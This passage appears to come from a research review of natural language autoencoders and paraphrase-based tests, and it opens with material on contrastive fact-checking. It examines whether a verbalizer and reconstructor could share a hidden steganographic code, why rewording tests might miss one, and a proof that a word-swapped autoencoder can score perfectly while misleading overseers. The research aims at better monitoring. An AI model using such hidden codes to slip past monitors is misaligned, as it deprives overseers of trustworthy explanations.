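The two papers describe the plain classifier's training data differently. Its eleven scores are identical in both, as are those for added paraphrases and for wholly random pairs. The journal article describes all of these as runs with 2% of the labels. The conference paper says they used about 16,000 training pairs or samples, which for the plain classifier would be nearly the whole labelled pool. If the conference paper is right, CPIL beat a classifier trained on some fifty times as many labels, which is a stronger result for label efficiency, but the 4.23-point difference would no longer measure the effect of the contrastive stage alone.

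### Does back-translation keep the label?

CPIL gives each back-translated example the label of its original. Chen and colleagues keep every translation without checking it, and they acknowledge that a small change to a name, number, date or negation could make the label wrong.

PAWS provides an estimate of how often back-translation fails to produce a paraphrase. Raters judged 26,897 pairs of Wikipedia sentences made by translating into German and back, and accepted 94.9% as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues had already filtered the pairs for high word overlap, and they didn't use back-translation on Quora questions because the translations were poor. Translation has improved since 2019, so the figure is only a rough guide to the quality of the paraphrases CPIL received.

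Suppose each translation of a claim has an independent 5% chance of changing its meaning. A pair of the original and a translation is then faulty 5% of the time, and a pair of two translations nearly 10%. With three pairs of each kind per example, about one positive pair in thirteen would teach the encoder to ignore a real difference. Errors in translating the document would raise this share.

Not every such error makes the label wrong. If a translation drops a detail from a supported claim, the claim is normally still supported. An unsupported claim is more at risk. If only the month is wrong in "the bridge closed in March", dropping "in March" leaves a true claim that CPIL still treats as unsupported. Losing detail from the document has the opposite effect, since it can remove the evidence for a supported claim.

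The choice of language greatly affects the results, but the best language varies. With 2% of the labels, the journal version scores 77.95 using only Spanish, 74.08 using only French and 73.10 using only Chinese. The French and Chinese scores are below the plain classifier's 76.81. In their conference paper, Lin and colleagues had found Chinese the best and Spanish the worst, which they explained by Chinese being more distant from English and so, they thought, producing more varied paraphrases. CCHD does best with French. These reversals make explanations based on grammar doubtful.

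Both CPIL papers propose entailment-based filters as future work. Arakelyan and colleagues' human check is encouraging, since 99% of the rewordings that passed a two-way entailment test were equivalent, against 94.9% of the back-translations in PAWS. The texts and the methods of rewording differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the filter. The filter also wouldn't fix the selection of negatives, where CPIL's rule can still discard a one-word contradiction for being too similar to a paraphrase.

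## Rewording and reordering the text given to an activation reconstructor

An activation reconstructor returns a vector of thousands of numbers, and almost any change to the text moves that vector at least a little. The effect of a rewording is therefore judged by how far the vector moves, whereas a fact checker returns one of two verdicts, so it is enough to check whether the verdict changed.

The two experiments that measure this were designed to detect *steganography*, which is information hidden in ordinary-looking text. If the verbalizer and reconstructor shared a code hidden in the wording, an outsider's rewrite would disrupt it and make the reconstruction worse.

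### Bullet order, paraphrase and French

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions in several ways, gave them to the reconstructor, and measured how much the FVE fell. Some of the rewrites keep the meaning: shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing, and translating into French. Each would disrupt a different kind of hidden code. Shuffling would disrupt a code that relies on the order of the bullet points. A description has four or five of them, and five can be ordered in 120 ways, enough to encode almost seven bits. Paraphrasing would disrupt a code that relies on the choice between synonyms, and translating into French replaces nearly every word.

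These rewrites caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow over training. The lack of growth is good evidence against a code. If reinforcement learning were teaching the verbalizer a code, an outsider's rewrite should reduce FVE more as training went on.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE much more. One removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops because both rewrites remove information, although the gap in FVE may also have grown late in training.

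That explanation is convincing for the summaries. The coherence rewrite is more puzzling because removing contradictory claims hurt the reconstruction, even though at least one of any two contradictory claims must be false. But a false claim can still be informative. For example, the verbalizer wrote that one text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The text never names that work, but it is about Korean historical records. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, true claims mattered most to the reconstruction, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy.

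Rewording can also fail to reveal a code in which the claims themselves carry the hidden information. Suppose the verbalizer learned to write "the text mentions a king" whenever an activation had some feature unrelated to kings. The paraphrase and the French translation would still mention a king, so the reconstructor would decode the claim as before and the FVE would hardly change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't expect their result to hold under unlimited training, because they think the method would probably degenerate into steganography with enough optimisation pressure. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE went up. Even with the warm start, writing quality fell steadily during training. They list text that only *seems* interpretable as a possible limitation, and say it is unclear whether the problem will stay benign as the method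 develops.

FVE is an average over many activations, so it can hide rare failures. If 5% of paraphrases each lowered FVE by 0.4 and the rest had no effect, the average drop would be only 0.02.

### How far a rewrite moves the reconstruction

Denamganaï measured the effect one conversation at a time, on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Let $z$ be the verbalizer's description of an activation, $z'$ an altered version, and $z_{\text{other}}$ the description of an activation from a different conversation. The *damage* is the angle by which the reconstruction moves, as a fraction of the angle to the other description's reconstruction:

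$$D(z') = \frac{\angle\big(\mathrm{AR}(z),\, \mathrm{AR}(z')\big)}{\angle\big(\mathrm{AR}(z),\, \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{other}})\big)}.$$

A damage of 0 means that the reconstruction did not move, and 1 means that it moved as far as if the text had described another conversation.

Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote the descriptions at two strengths. The light rewrite changed only vocabulary, and the heavy one also changed sentence structure. Placeholders kept any quotations from being reworded. The rewriter had no part in training the NLA, but it isn't fully independent because the verbalizer is built from a model in the same family.

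Rewriting did little damage. The median across 60 conversations was 0.021, which would be a movement of about one degree if the other conversation's reconstruction were 50 degrees away. The share of reconstructions that matched the right conversation out of 40 was 0.917 both before and after rewriting, compared with 0.025 for guessing. Before running the experiment, Denamganaï had registered the prediction that rewriting would do substantial damage, because agents that train only with each other often settle on arbitrary conventions.

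The damage figures are useful mainly for comparing one kind of edit with another. As Denamganaï points out, the relation between angle and information isn't linear, and descriptions of different conversations still share a format and a register. A damage of 0.021 therefore doesn't mean the description lost 2.1% of its information.

### Scrambled words

Shuffling the words of a description caused damage of 0.152, about seven times as much as rewording it. Denamganaï infers that any convention the verbalizer and reconstructor share lies in word order, not word choice.

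Scrambling also destroys ordinary meaning. "The user corrects the assistant" and "the assistant corrects the user" contain the same words, and a reader with no private code should respond to the difference. So the 0.152 may include no private convention at all. The bullet-point test avoids this problem because it moves whole snippets and keeps the words inside them in order. Denamganaï conjectures that shuffling damage gives a lower bound on the information hidden in word order, but this would hold only if shuffling removed nothing that an outsider could read.

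It is perhaps more surprising that scrambling does so little damage. A scrambled description no longer makes clear who did what, but its reconstruction is still much closer to the original than to another conversation's. The reconstructor handles rewording well and scrambling fairly well, and both preserve the general subject.

### Does it matter who chose the words?

A small effect of rewording could mean that authorship doesn't matter, or that the test is too weak to detect its effect. Denamganaï therefore swapped some words for others that the verbalizer itself ranked highly at the same position, and compared these versions with the outside paraphrases, matching the two on the fraction of words changed. The outside paraphrases did more damage, by 0.073 ± 0.034 ($p = 0.041$).

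The 0.073 difference is weak evidence of a shared convention. It is more than three times the median damage from rewording, so it can't describe a typical rewrite. It probably comes from the heavier rewrites or from a few very damaging ones. The comparison also changes sentence structure along with the author. Swapping words leaves each replacement in its original place, while a heavy paraphrase rebuilds the sentence. The shuffling result suggests that the reconstructor is sensitive to order, so some or all of the difference could be due to structure. A fairer control would have the verbalizer's own model restructure the sentences too.

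The other warning sign is that 5% of the rewrites caused damage above 0.25, even though a judge model had classified them as preserving the meaning. According to Denamganaï, a human monitor couldn't tell from reading the text which rewrites would do this.

With one rewrite for each of 60 conversations, 5% would be three rewrites, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The judge may also have been wrong about those three. Human raters rejected about 5% of the back-translations in PAWS, so a few faulty paraphrases would not be surprising. The reconstructor should respond to rewrites that change the meaning, but if these preserved it, the reconstructor has a serious weakness that the median doesn't show. People could find out whether the meaning changed by comparing the worst rewrites with the originals, claim by claim.

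### When wording can't explain a failure

Denamganaï wants to use invariance to rewording to interpret a different test, in which a reader has to score a true account above its rivals. The reader might fail because of unfamiliar wording or a poor response to content. Denamganaï conjectures that if rewording barely changes the reader's scores, unfamiliar wording can't explain the failure.

As introduced earlier, a score is the sum of a meaning term $g$ and a form term $e$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. The meaning gap between the true account $c_0$ and a rival $c_k$ is $g(m(c_0)) - g(m(c_k))$. The true account scores higher in any wording if the gap is above $2\varepsilon$, and the rival does if the gap is below $-2\varepsilon$. In between, the wording can determine which scores higher. The AUC is therefore at least the fraction of rivals with a gap above $2\varepsilon$, and at most the fraction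 with a gap above $-2\varepsilon$.

Suppose the true account is "the user asks about trademark rules". The following made-up numbers are a reader's meaning gaps for four rival accounts.

| Rival's subject | Meaning gap | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | $\varepsilon = 0.11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rules | 0.10 | true account wins | true account wins | undecided |
| Privacy rules | 0.03 | true account wins | undecided | undecided |
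| Patent rules | –0.03 | rival wins | undecided | undecided |
| Copyright rules | –0.07 | rival wins | rival wins | undecided |
| **Possible AUC** | | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the reader's chance-level score comes entirely from how it responds to meaning, and no rewording would improve it, whereas with $\varepsilon = 0.11$, the same meaning gaps are compatible with any score.

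More generally, a failure shows that the meaning gap was at most $2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the reader must have reconstructed the activation either almost as well from the false version as from the true one, or better. This inference requires a reliable value for $\varepsilon$.

### Why the median isn't enough

Denamganaï says that the difficulty lies entirely in assuming that meaning and form contribute additively to a reader's score. We can always split the score this way by defining $g$ as the average score over all wordings of a meaning and $e$ as the remainder. The restrictive part is assuming that a single small $\varepsilon$ bounds $e$ for every account. If form and meaning interact, a reader's score could vary little across wordings of one account and a lot across wordings of another.

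The rewording experiment can't rule this out because it altered only the verbalizer's own descriptions. The accounts in the ranking test come from another model, and the rivals were never reworded. Denamganaï's partial answer is that the same outside model writes both the true accounts and the rivals, so unfamiliar authorship shouldn't favour either. But two texts by the same model can still differ in how well their wording suits the reconstructor.

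The size of $\varepsilon$ is a more immediate problem, because it has to cover the worst wording, while the headline result is a median. Suppose a reader scores an account by the cosine between its reconstruction and the activation. If a rewording moves the reconstruction by an angle $\theta$, its angle to the activation changes by at most $\theta$, so the score changes by at most $\theta$ in radians. If we again assume that another conversation's reconstruction is 50 degrees away, the median damage of 0.021 allows the score to change by about 0.02, and a damage of 0.25 allows about 0.22.

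Two wordings of the same meaning can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$, so these changes correspond to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.11$, the outer columns of the table. At the median, we could attribute every failure to content, but for the worst 5% of rewrites, every comparison would be undecided. A large movement may not change the score by the maximum amount, because the reconstruction can move in a direction other than straight toward or away from the activation. But the size of the movement alone doesn't show whether this happened.

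Testing more paraphrases couldn't prove the bound either, because any finite sample leaves out wordings that might exceed $\varepsilon$. It could, however, show that $\varepsilon$ is larger than we thought.

A weaker, statistical version of the argument would still hold. Suppose the form term exceeds $\varepsilon$ for a share $p$ of wordings. When two accounts are compared, the chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ for either one is at most $2p$, so each limit on the AUC loosens by at most $2p$. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover 95% of wordings, the limits loosen by 0.10, which might be tolerable. If it covers only half of them, as a median does, the limits loosen by 1 and no longer constrain the AUC. The argument therefore depends on the upper tail of the damage, measured on both true accounts and rivals.

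### Passing the test by ignoring details

A perfect result on rewording would not test $g$. A reconstructor could identify only the general topic of a description and return the average activation for that topic. It would produce the same vector for the sentence about trademark rules and its paraphrase, because both concern intellectual property, so the damage would be zero. It would also produce that vector for the false sentence about copyright. It could still tell apart the 40 conversations in the retrieval test if they are about different topics. The damage measure excludes a reconstructor that gives every text the same output, because the denominator would be zero, but it does not exclude one that responds only to topic.

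One comparison in the experiment does test whether the reconstructor responds to content. Denamganaï changed the meaning of the descriptions by replacing some of their words with words from other conversations' descriptions. Each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, be absent from the conversation, and not be too close in meaning to the word it replaced. These edits did more damage than faithful paraphrases that altered a similar share of the words, so the reconstructor responds to more than the share of words changed.

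However, a paraphrase usually changes many words, so an edit matched to it introduces many new words at once. That can change the topic, which even the imaginary reader would notice. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" is a much smaller edit. When Denamganaï tested rival accounts with only one or two false claims, the reconstructor's modest preference for the true account was no longer distinguishable from zero after the true account was paraphrased.

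## Ranking a true account above near-identical false ones

An overseer who wants to know whether a user asked about trademarks or copyright needs a reader that can tell the two apart. NLA training doesn't require this ability because it never includes a false description for contrast.

Denamganaï therefore separates two tasks. *Identification* means picking the true account of a conversation out of accounts of other conversations, and *discrimination* means picking it out of false accounts of the same conversation. In both tasks a monitor scores a *lineup* of one true account and up to eight others. A lineup removes the need for a threshold, because the monitor only has to score the true account above the others.

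### Writing the true accounts and their rivals

In an early version of the experiment, Denamganaï took the verbalizer's own description as the true account and edited it to make rivals. This assumed the description was true, although verbalizers often invent details. The later version bases the true accounts on the conversations themselves, using 100 chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reads each transcript up to the token that supplies the activation, at the end of the assistant's reply, and writes accounts of one or two sentences. Each account covers one aspect: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user does or what the assistant does. The same model then checks the accounts against the transcripts, and 66 of the 400 fail.

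The model makes rivals by rewriting each surviving account with one or two claims changed and everything else kept as close to the original as it can. In one case, a "reality-shifting adventure" becomes a "time-traveling adventure". A rival must read fluently and keep at least 60% of the account's words, or 50% if two claims change. Any content word it introduces must be absent from the transcript.

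The rival must also be false, which was harder to check. When Denamganaï asked the Qwen model whether a transcript supported a rival, strict wording made it reject true accounts, and loose wording made it accept the time-traveling adventure. Showing it the true account and the rival side by side worked better, but the model tended to choose whichever came first. Given two *true* accounts of the same aspect, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. So a rival stays in the lineup only if the model prefers the true account in both orders. After three attempts at filling the 668 lineups, 76 were still empty and 367 had fewer than eight rivals. A fairly small model could reject all the remaining rivals given the transcript, so they are probably easier to reject than a random false edit.

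Finally, the model rewords the true account as thoroughly as it can, while the rivals stay unchanged. The rewording must pass the two-way equivalence test described earlier. The true account shares most of its words with every rival in the original lineup, but in the paraphrased lineup it is worded differently from the rivals, which still resemble one another. A monitor that responds only to meaning would do equally well on both lineups.

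The entailment model in that equivalence test has a known weakness. It gave a 97.6% probability that the reality-shifting account entails the time-traveling one. Denamganaï therefore doesn't use it to reject rival accounts, but still relies on it to check paraphrases, on the grounds that they differ only in wording. The test is supposed to establish whether they do, so a few faulty paraphrases may have passed.

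### What each monitor reads

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's explanation of it, and $c$ is a candidate account. Two monitors use the reconstructor, $\mathrm{AR}$. The first scores a candidate by $\cos(\mathrm{AR}(c), h)$, which compares the candidate's reconstruction with the activation. This monitor has unusually favourable conditions, because no human overseer could make that comparison and the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer. The second scores a candidate by $\cos(\mathrm{AR}(z), \mathrm{AR}(c))$, which compares the reconstructions of the explanation and the candidate without using $h$.

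A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stands in for a human reader. It reads the explanation, reasons step by step and names the candidate that the explanation entails. In a separate run, it reads the transcript instead. A small entailment model performs the same two tasks with less compute. The last monitor is a linear probe, which predicts a sentence embedding of the transcript from $h$ and picks the candidate whose embedding is closest. Denamganaï fitted the probe on 700 other conversations.

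The score is the AUC, the share of rivals that the monitor places below the true account, averaged over conversations. DeepSeek names one candidate and leaves the rest tied, with each tie counting as half a win. In a full lineup of nine, naming the true account 32% of the time would give an AUC of about 0.615, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which would name it 11% of the time.

### Subtracting what the lineup gives away

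An AUC above 0.5 doesn't prove that the evidence helped. Rivals are edited sentences, and an edit can leave traces. A reader who knows nothing about the conversation may still guess that the plainer of two sentences is the original. To measure this, Denamganaï reruns every monitor on the same lineups with the activation, explanation or transcript of a different conversation. The resulting AUC is the *floor*, and the reported score is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence closes:

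$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

DeepSeek scores 0.615 when it reads the explanations, against a floor of 0.563. This gain of 0.052 is 12% of the possible 0.437. More than half of DeepSeek's advantage over guessing comes from the lineup alone.

Denamganaï acknowledges that the wrong evidence may mislead a monitor as well as withhold information. An explanation of some other conversation can lead a monitor to favour a rival account, which would lower the floor and inflate the gain. This matters for the reconstructor, which scores an AUC of 0.537 when reading the activation, against a floor of 0.438, a gain of 17.7%. Measured from 0.5, the gain would be 7%.

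### Results for Qwen2.5-7B

Of the 100 conversations, 96 kept at least one lineup with rivals. The table gives each monitor's gain, with its AUC and floor in brackets. Every gain below 8% is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Monitor and its evidence | True account verbatim | True account paraphrased | Identification, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, transcript | 99.7% (0.999, 0.603) | 91.8% (0.965, 0.575) | 94.7% |
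| Entailment model, transcript | 62.9% (0.815, 0.501) | not run | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek, explanation | 12.0% (0.615, 0.563) | 12.5% (0.591, 0.533) | 73.3% |
| Entailment model, explanation | 7.4% (0.539, 0.502) | 2.6% (0.624, 0.614) | 2.6% |
| Reconstructor, explanation | 17.8% (0.526, 0.424) | 2.0% (0.421, 0.410) | 58.4% |
| Reconstructor, activation | 17.7% (0.537, 0.438) | 2.4% (0.414, 0.400) | 60.2% |
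| Linear probe, activation | 17.3% (0.658, 0.586) | 4.9% (0.587, 0.565) | 73.6% |

Finding the right conversation is far easier than finding the right claim about it. The monitors that read an explanation or an activation close 58% to 74% of the distance on the first task and at most 18% on the second, leaving aside the entailment model, which gets almost nothing from the explanations. Nearly every lineup can be solved from the transcript. This high accuracy is partly built in, because a model reading the same transcript selected the rival claims. Accuracy from the transcript drops by eight points under paraphrase, which also limits how many of the paraphrases can be badly wrong.

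Paraphrasing the true account almost eliminates the reconstructor's gain from the activation. The 95% interval for this gain is 11.5% to 23.7% with the verbatim accounts and –6.6% to 10.7% with the paraphrased ones. The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same explanations, the gain for a reconstructor from a different NLA falls from 18.1% to 7.3%.

On raw scores, the reconstructor's AUC against paraphrased accounts is 0.414, so it scores the *false* account higher in 59% of comparisons. With another conversation's activation, it does so in 60%. The correct activation therefore changes the result by little more than a percentage point, and the ranking depends almost entirely on how the accounts are worded. On these short accounts, the form term $e$ outweighs the meaning term $g$, so content alone can't explain the reconstructor's failures.

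Vocabulary may explain why it did better on the verbatim accounts. The Qwen model could see the transcript when it wrote them and could reuse its terms, while the filters required every rival to include words that are not in the transcript. A reader could therefore do better by matching words to the conversation's general vocabulary, without evaluating any claim. Rewording the true account replaces some of the shared terms and removes this advantage.

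DeepSeek's gain from the explanations is the same in both forms, so it passes the test of paraphrase invariance, but it still rejects few of the false accounts. The explanations seem to be mostly at fault, because the same model picks out the true account when given the transcript. They seldom contain the claim that distinguishes the true account from the false ones. In a control, Denamganaï added the sentence "It mentions zorblax" to each true account and a matching line to the explanation. DeepSeek's AUC rose to 0.976, so it does use such a claim when the explanation contains one.

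The data don't establish that a language model reads explanations better than a reconstructor does. On paraphrased accounts, DeepSeek's gain exceeds those of the reconstructors and the probe by 5.2 to 10.5 points, but Denamganaï cautions that none of these differences is significant. The 96 conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek's gain is above zero, while the other gains might be zero.

The sample is narrow in other ways too. The verbalizer wrote only one explanation per conversation, and a rerun could change it. One small model wrote all the accounts, rivals and paraphrases and ran most of the filters. It belongs to the same family as the verbalizer, so the two could share similar phrasing. The judge, DeepSeek, comes from another family, and replacing it with a larger Qwen model changed the scores very little, so a judge's bias toward text from its own model family doesn't explain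 the results.

Denamganaï repeated the experiment on 93 conversations with the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, which shares no pretraining with the generator. Its explanations contain more of the relevant detail. DeepSeek gains 26% from them on verbatim accounts and 25% on paraphrased ones. This is about twice what it gains from Qwen's explanations, but only a quarter of what it gains from the transcript. Gemma's reconstructor gains 22% on verbatim accounts and nothing on paraphrased ones.

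### A bound from smoothness

Denamganaï conjectures that these results follow from the training objective and would recur in other NLAs. The most concrete form, J.1(b), turns the earlier point that similar strings get similar vectors into a bound. Suppose changing a fraction $\delta$ of an account's words moves its reconstruction by an angle of at most $L\delta$. As before, the score changes by no more than this angle in radians. If the false accounts differ from the true one in at most a fraction $w$ of their words, the true account's average lead over them is therefore at most $CLw$, where $C$ is a geometric constant that we can set to 1.

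Suppose also that the lead varies between conversations like Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The true account then wins with probability at most $\Phi(CLw/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve passes through one half at zero and never rises more steeply than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{CLw}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The paper gives no values for the constants. If $C = 1$, $L = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and the rival changes one word in six, as in the trademark example, then $w \approx 0.17$ and the bound is about 0.57. A reader this smooth can hardly do better than chance, even when the changed word makes the rival account clearly false.

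Such a reader need not be invariant to paraphrase. Like the wording-driven reader described earlier, it can respond six times as strongly to a paraphrase that changes every word as to this false rival. Smoothness over wording therefore limits the response we want, to the false rival, while allowing a larger unwanted response to the paraphrase.

The bound is less useful for the actual reconstructor, which needs an $L$ above 0.1 to identify conversations. In the early version of the experiment, substituting another conversation's description raised the reconstruction's error by 23.86 degrees, or 0.42 radians. Even if the two descriptions had no words in common, $L$ would have to be at least 0.42, which raises the bound in the example to 0.78. Changing one word in a full description, about 2% of the text, moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees. That implies an $L$ of about 1.4, so the bound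 exceeds 1 and excludes nothing.

The direction of the movement explains more than its size. A typical reconstruction already missed its activation by about 22 degrees, and one-word edits moved it almost at right angles to that error. A sideways step of $\delta$ from a point at distance $R$ increases the distance by roughly

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\tan R},$$

which is 0.055 degrees for a step of 1.6 degrees at a distance of 22. This is close to what Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim, which increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average. The false word does move the vector, but hardly any farther from the activation. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so this is roughly what we would see if the movement had nothing to do with truth.

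The weakest and safest form of the conjecture is only that a perfectly trained NLA *could* identify every activation and still do no better than chance at ranking the true account above its rivals. That would happen if activations recorded only a conversation's general subject. The strongest form is that almost all perfectly trained NLAs would perform this way, which Denamganaï expects to be false. If the details that make an account true were also the ones needed for reconstruction, training would reward getting them right.

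### How a small shift can decide a ranking

Rewording a full description moved its reconstruction by a median of only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction. This seems hard to reconcile with a reconstructor that ranks false accounts above a reworded true one.

The texts differ, which is part of the answer. The full descriptions contain several snippets, and the rewriter left any quotations in them unchanged, so the descriptions kept much of what identified the conversation. The accounts in the lineups are only one or two sentences long, so a thorough rewording leaves little of the original wording for the reconstructor to use. The reconstructor was also never trained on texts that short.

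The more important part is the yardstick. In the early version, all the edits were to full descriptions, and each kind increased the reconstruction's error by a different amount:

| Edit to a full description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, all claims still true | 1.78° |
| Replaced by another conversation's description | 23.86° |

Rewording a description lowers its score about 7% as much as describing the wrong conversation does, so it rarely interferes with identification. But it lowers the score thirty times as much as the false claim does. If we reword the true description but not its false rival, the rewording will usually determine which scores higher. A reconstructor that looks almost invariant to paraphrase when we compare whole conversations can therefore still be too sensitive to wording to tell a true account from a rival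 that differs by a single claim.

Other measurements also indicate that single claims have little influence. For *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto audited individual claims in explanations from the same NLA. According to Denamganaï, only about 2% of the salient claims lowered the normalised reconstruction score by 0.05 or more when made false.

### Picking out a state without explaining it

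*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reaches a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. One example is the explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the state by locating it among all the states the model might be in, while the second *characterises* it by making a claim about what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If we replaced the second with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words happened to shift the vector.

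The paper connects this to Gottlob Frege's distinction between the *reference* of an expression, the thing it picks out, and its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. The example comes from an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers traced an internal step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The phrase about Dallas describes how the model got to Texas, while the nickname, though just as true of Texas, does not. A reconstructor that recovered only the reference would give both phrases the same score.

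These phrases aren't paraphrases in the sense used here, because neither entails the other without knowledge of geography. A reader that treats them alike misses a difference in content. If we tested invariance with texts that merely refer to the same thing, we would reward a reader for the failure that the paper describes.

The paper also borrows a requirement from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. Suppose someone believes that the model is softening bad news because an NLA's explanation includes that claim and the explanation reconstructed well. The belief is insensitive if a false clause would have scored equally well. Content sensitivity is a related test, but it changes the text while holding the world fixed, whereas Nozick's requirement concerns whether the belief would change if the world were different. That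 depends on the verbalizer as well as the reader.

The reconstructor does respond to some words that characterise a state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model as in the "rabbit" and "mouse" example, but changed "rewarded" to "penalized", the model's behaviour changed. The paper answers that the new word selected a different region of activation space, and that the score depends on where a word moves the vector, whether or not the word describes that place correctly. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a false clause *will* score as well as a true one. A false word that moved the reconstruction away from the activation would lower the score. How often that happens has to be measured, and for claims about the conversation, Denamganaï's figures suggest that the drop is usually tiny.

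As a remedy, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes editing a characterising clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, and readers should treat it as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. The paper also recommends that NLAs report identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, and that checks be stronger where mistakes would do more harm.

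### A test on claims about the model's reasoning

The lineups so far test accounts of what happened in a conversation, which anyone can check against the transcript. Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's own processing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, sometimes after a hint such as a professor's opinion or a glimpse of a hidden grading function. When the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option, the true account was that the hint had caused the switch. In control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model already gave without it, so the true account was that the hint had changed nothing. The transcripts look alike in both cases. They can be distinguished only by running the question without the hint, and no monitor sees that run.

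A monitor that knows the subject matter can score well on this test without detecting a hint's influence. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so blaming the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong gives an AUC of 0.82 on one of the two question sets. Denamganaï therefore also scored monitors on only the cases where every hint was wrong. With or without that restriction, no monitor reading an explanation or an activation closed more than 8% of the distance. None of the 465 explanations mentioned a hint, so a more sensitive reader couldn't have helped.

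The activation did contain relevant information. A linear probe trained to separate the two cases reached an AUC of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets, though these figures are slightly inflated because Denamganaï chose the best of nine token positions. For Gemma, the same position gave 0.87 and 0.76, and none of its 630 explanations mentioned the hint either.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B with 438 answers that a hint had changed and 438 that it hadn't. They improved the NLA in several ways, for example by letting the verbalizer read many layers at once. Results improved on most of their other tests but not on this one, and training beyond the first 100 steps didn't help either. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.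 Another possibility is that the information wasn't there yet at the point where they read the activation, the symbol marking the hinted option. Denamganaï's probe was close to chance at the hint and at the end of the options, and did best just before the answer, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

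## Private codes between the model that writes and the model that reads

If the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a private code that uses false statements, an NLA's explanation can allow good reconstruction while misleading an overseer or any other reader. The rewording tests showed little sign of such a code in released NLAs, but they would miss a code that survives rewording.

### A language with two sentences

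Suppose a hypothetical model has only two activations, $h_T$ when the user asks about trademarks and $h_C$ when the user asks about copyright. Two NLAs describe it, and each can write only two sentences, one about trademarks and one about copyright. The plain NLA writes the sentence that matches the activation. The swapped NLA writes the other sentence, and its reconstructor reverses the swap.

| Activation | Plain NLA writes | Swapped NLA writes | Both reconstruct |
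|---|---|---|---|
| $h_T$ | The user asks about trademark rules | The user asks about copyright rules | $h_T$ |
| $h_C$ | The user asks about copyright rules | The user asks about trademark rules | $h_C$ |

Both NLAs have a perfect FVE of 1. Someone who takes the sentences at face value will always pick the true account with the plain NLA and the false one with the swapped NLA, so the AUC is 1 for the plain NLA and 0 for the swapped one. If each verbalizer chose the wrong sentence 10% of the time, the AUCs would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the FVEs would still be equal.

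Denamganaï proves that this holds for any NLA. Let $\sigma$ be a one-to-one relabelling of all the texts that an NLA can write. The relabelled verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ wherever the original wrote $z$, and the relabelled reconstructor applies $\sigma^{-1}$ before it reads. The round trip from activation to reconstruction is then

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV},$$

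the same as before. FVE and average cosine similarity depend on the pair only through this round trip, so no relabelling changes them.

An outside reader doesn't apply $\sigma^{-1}$. Write $J_M(\mathrm{AV})$ for the AUC of a monitor $M$ that reads a verbalizer's explanations, and $M\circ\sigma$ for the monitor that treats each text $z$ as $M$ would treat $\sigma(z)$. Then

$$J_M(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = J_{M\circ\sigma}(\mathrm{AV}).$$

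Relabelling the explanations therefore has the same effect as giving the monitor the wrong dictionary. The monitor's AUC is guaranteed to stay the same only if it doesn't depend on what the words mean, as when the monitor ignores the explanations. With a random $\sigma$, the explanations become unrelated texts and the AUC falls to its floor. So no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that an outside reader can use the explanations.

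The proof shows that misleading NLAs with excellent scores exist, but not that training will find them. Denamganaï acknowledges that the two kinds of score may be correlated among the NLAs that training produces. The warm start teaches the pair ordinary English, and the loss doesn't reward replacing a word with another that works equally well. But it doesn't reward repairing a bad convention either. Denamganaï cites an NLA that other researchers had warm-started on deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normally trained NLA, although a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normally trained one.

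### Passing both tests with the words swapped

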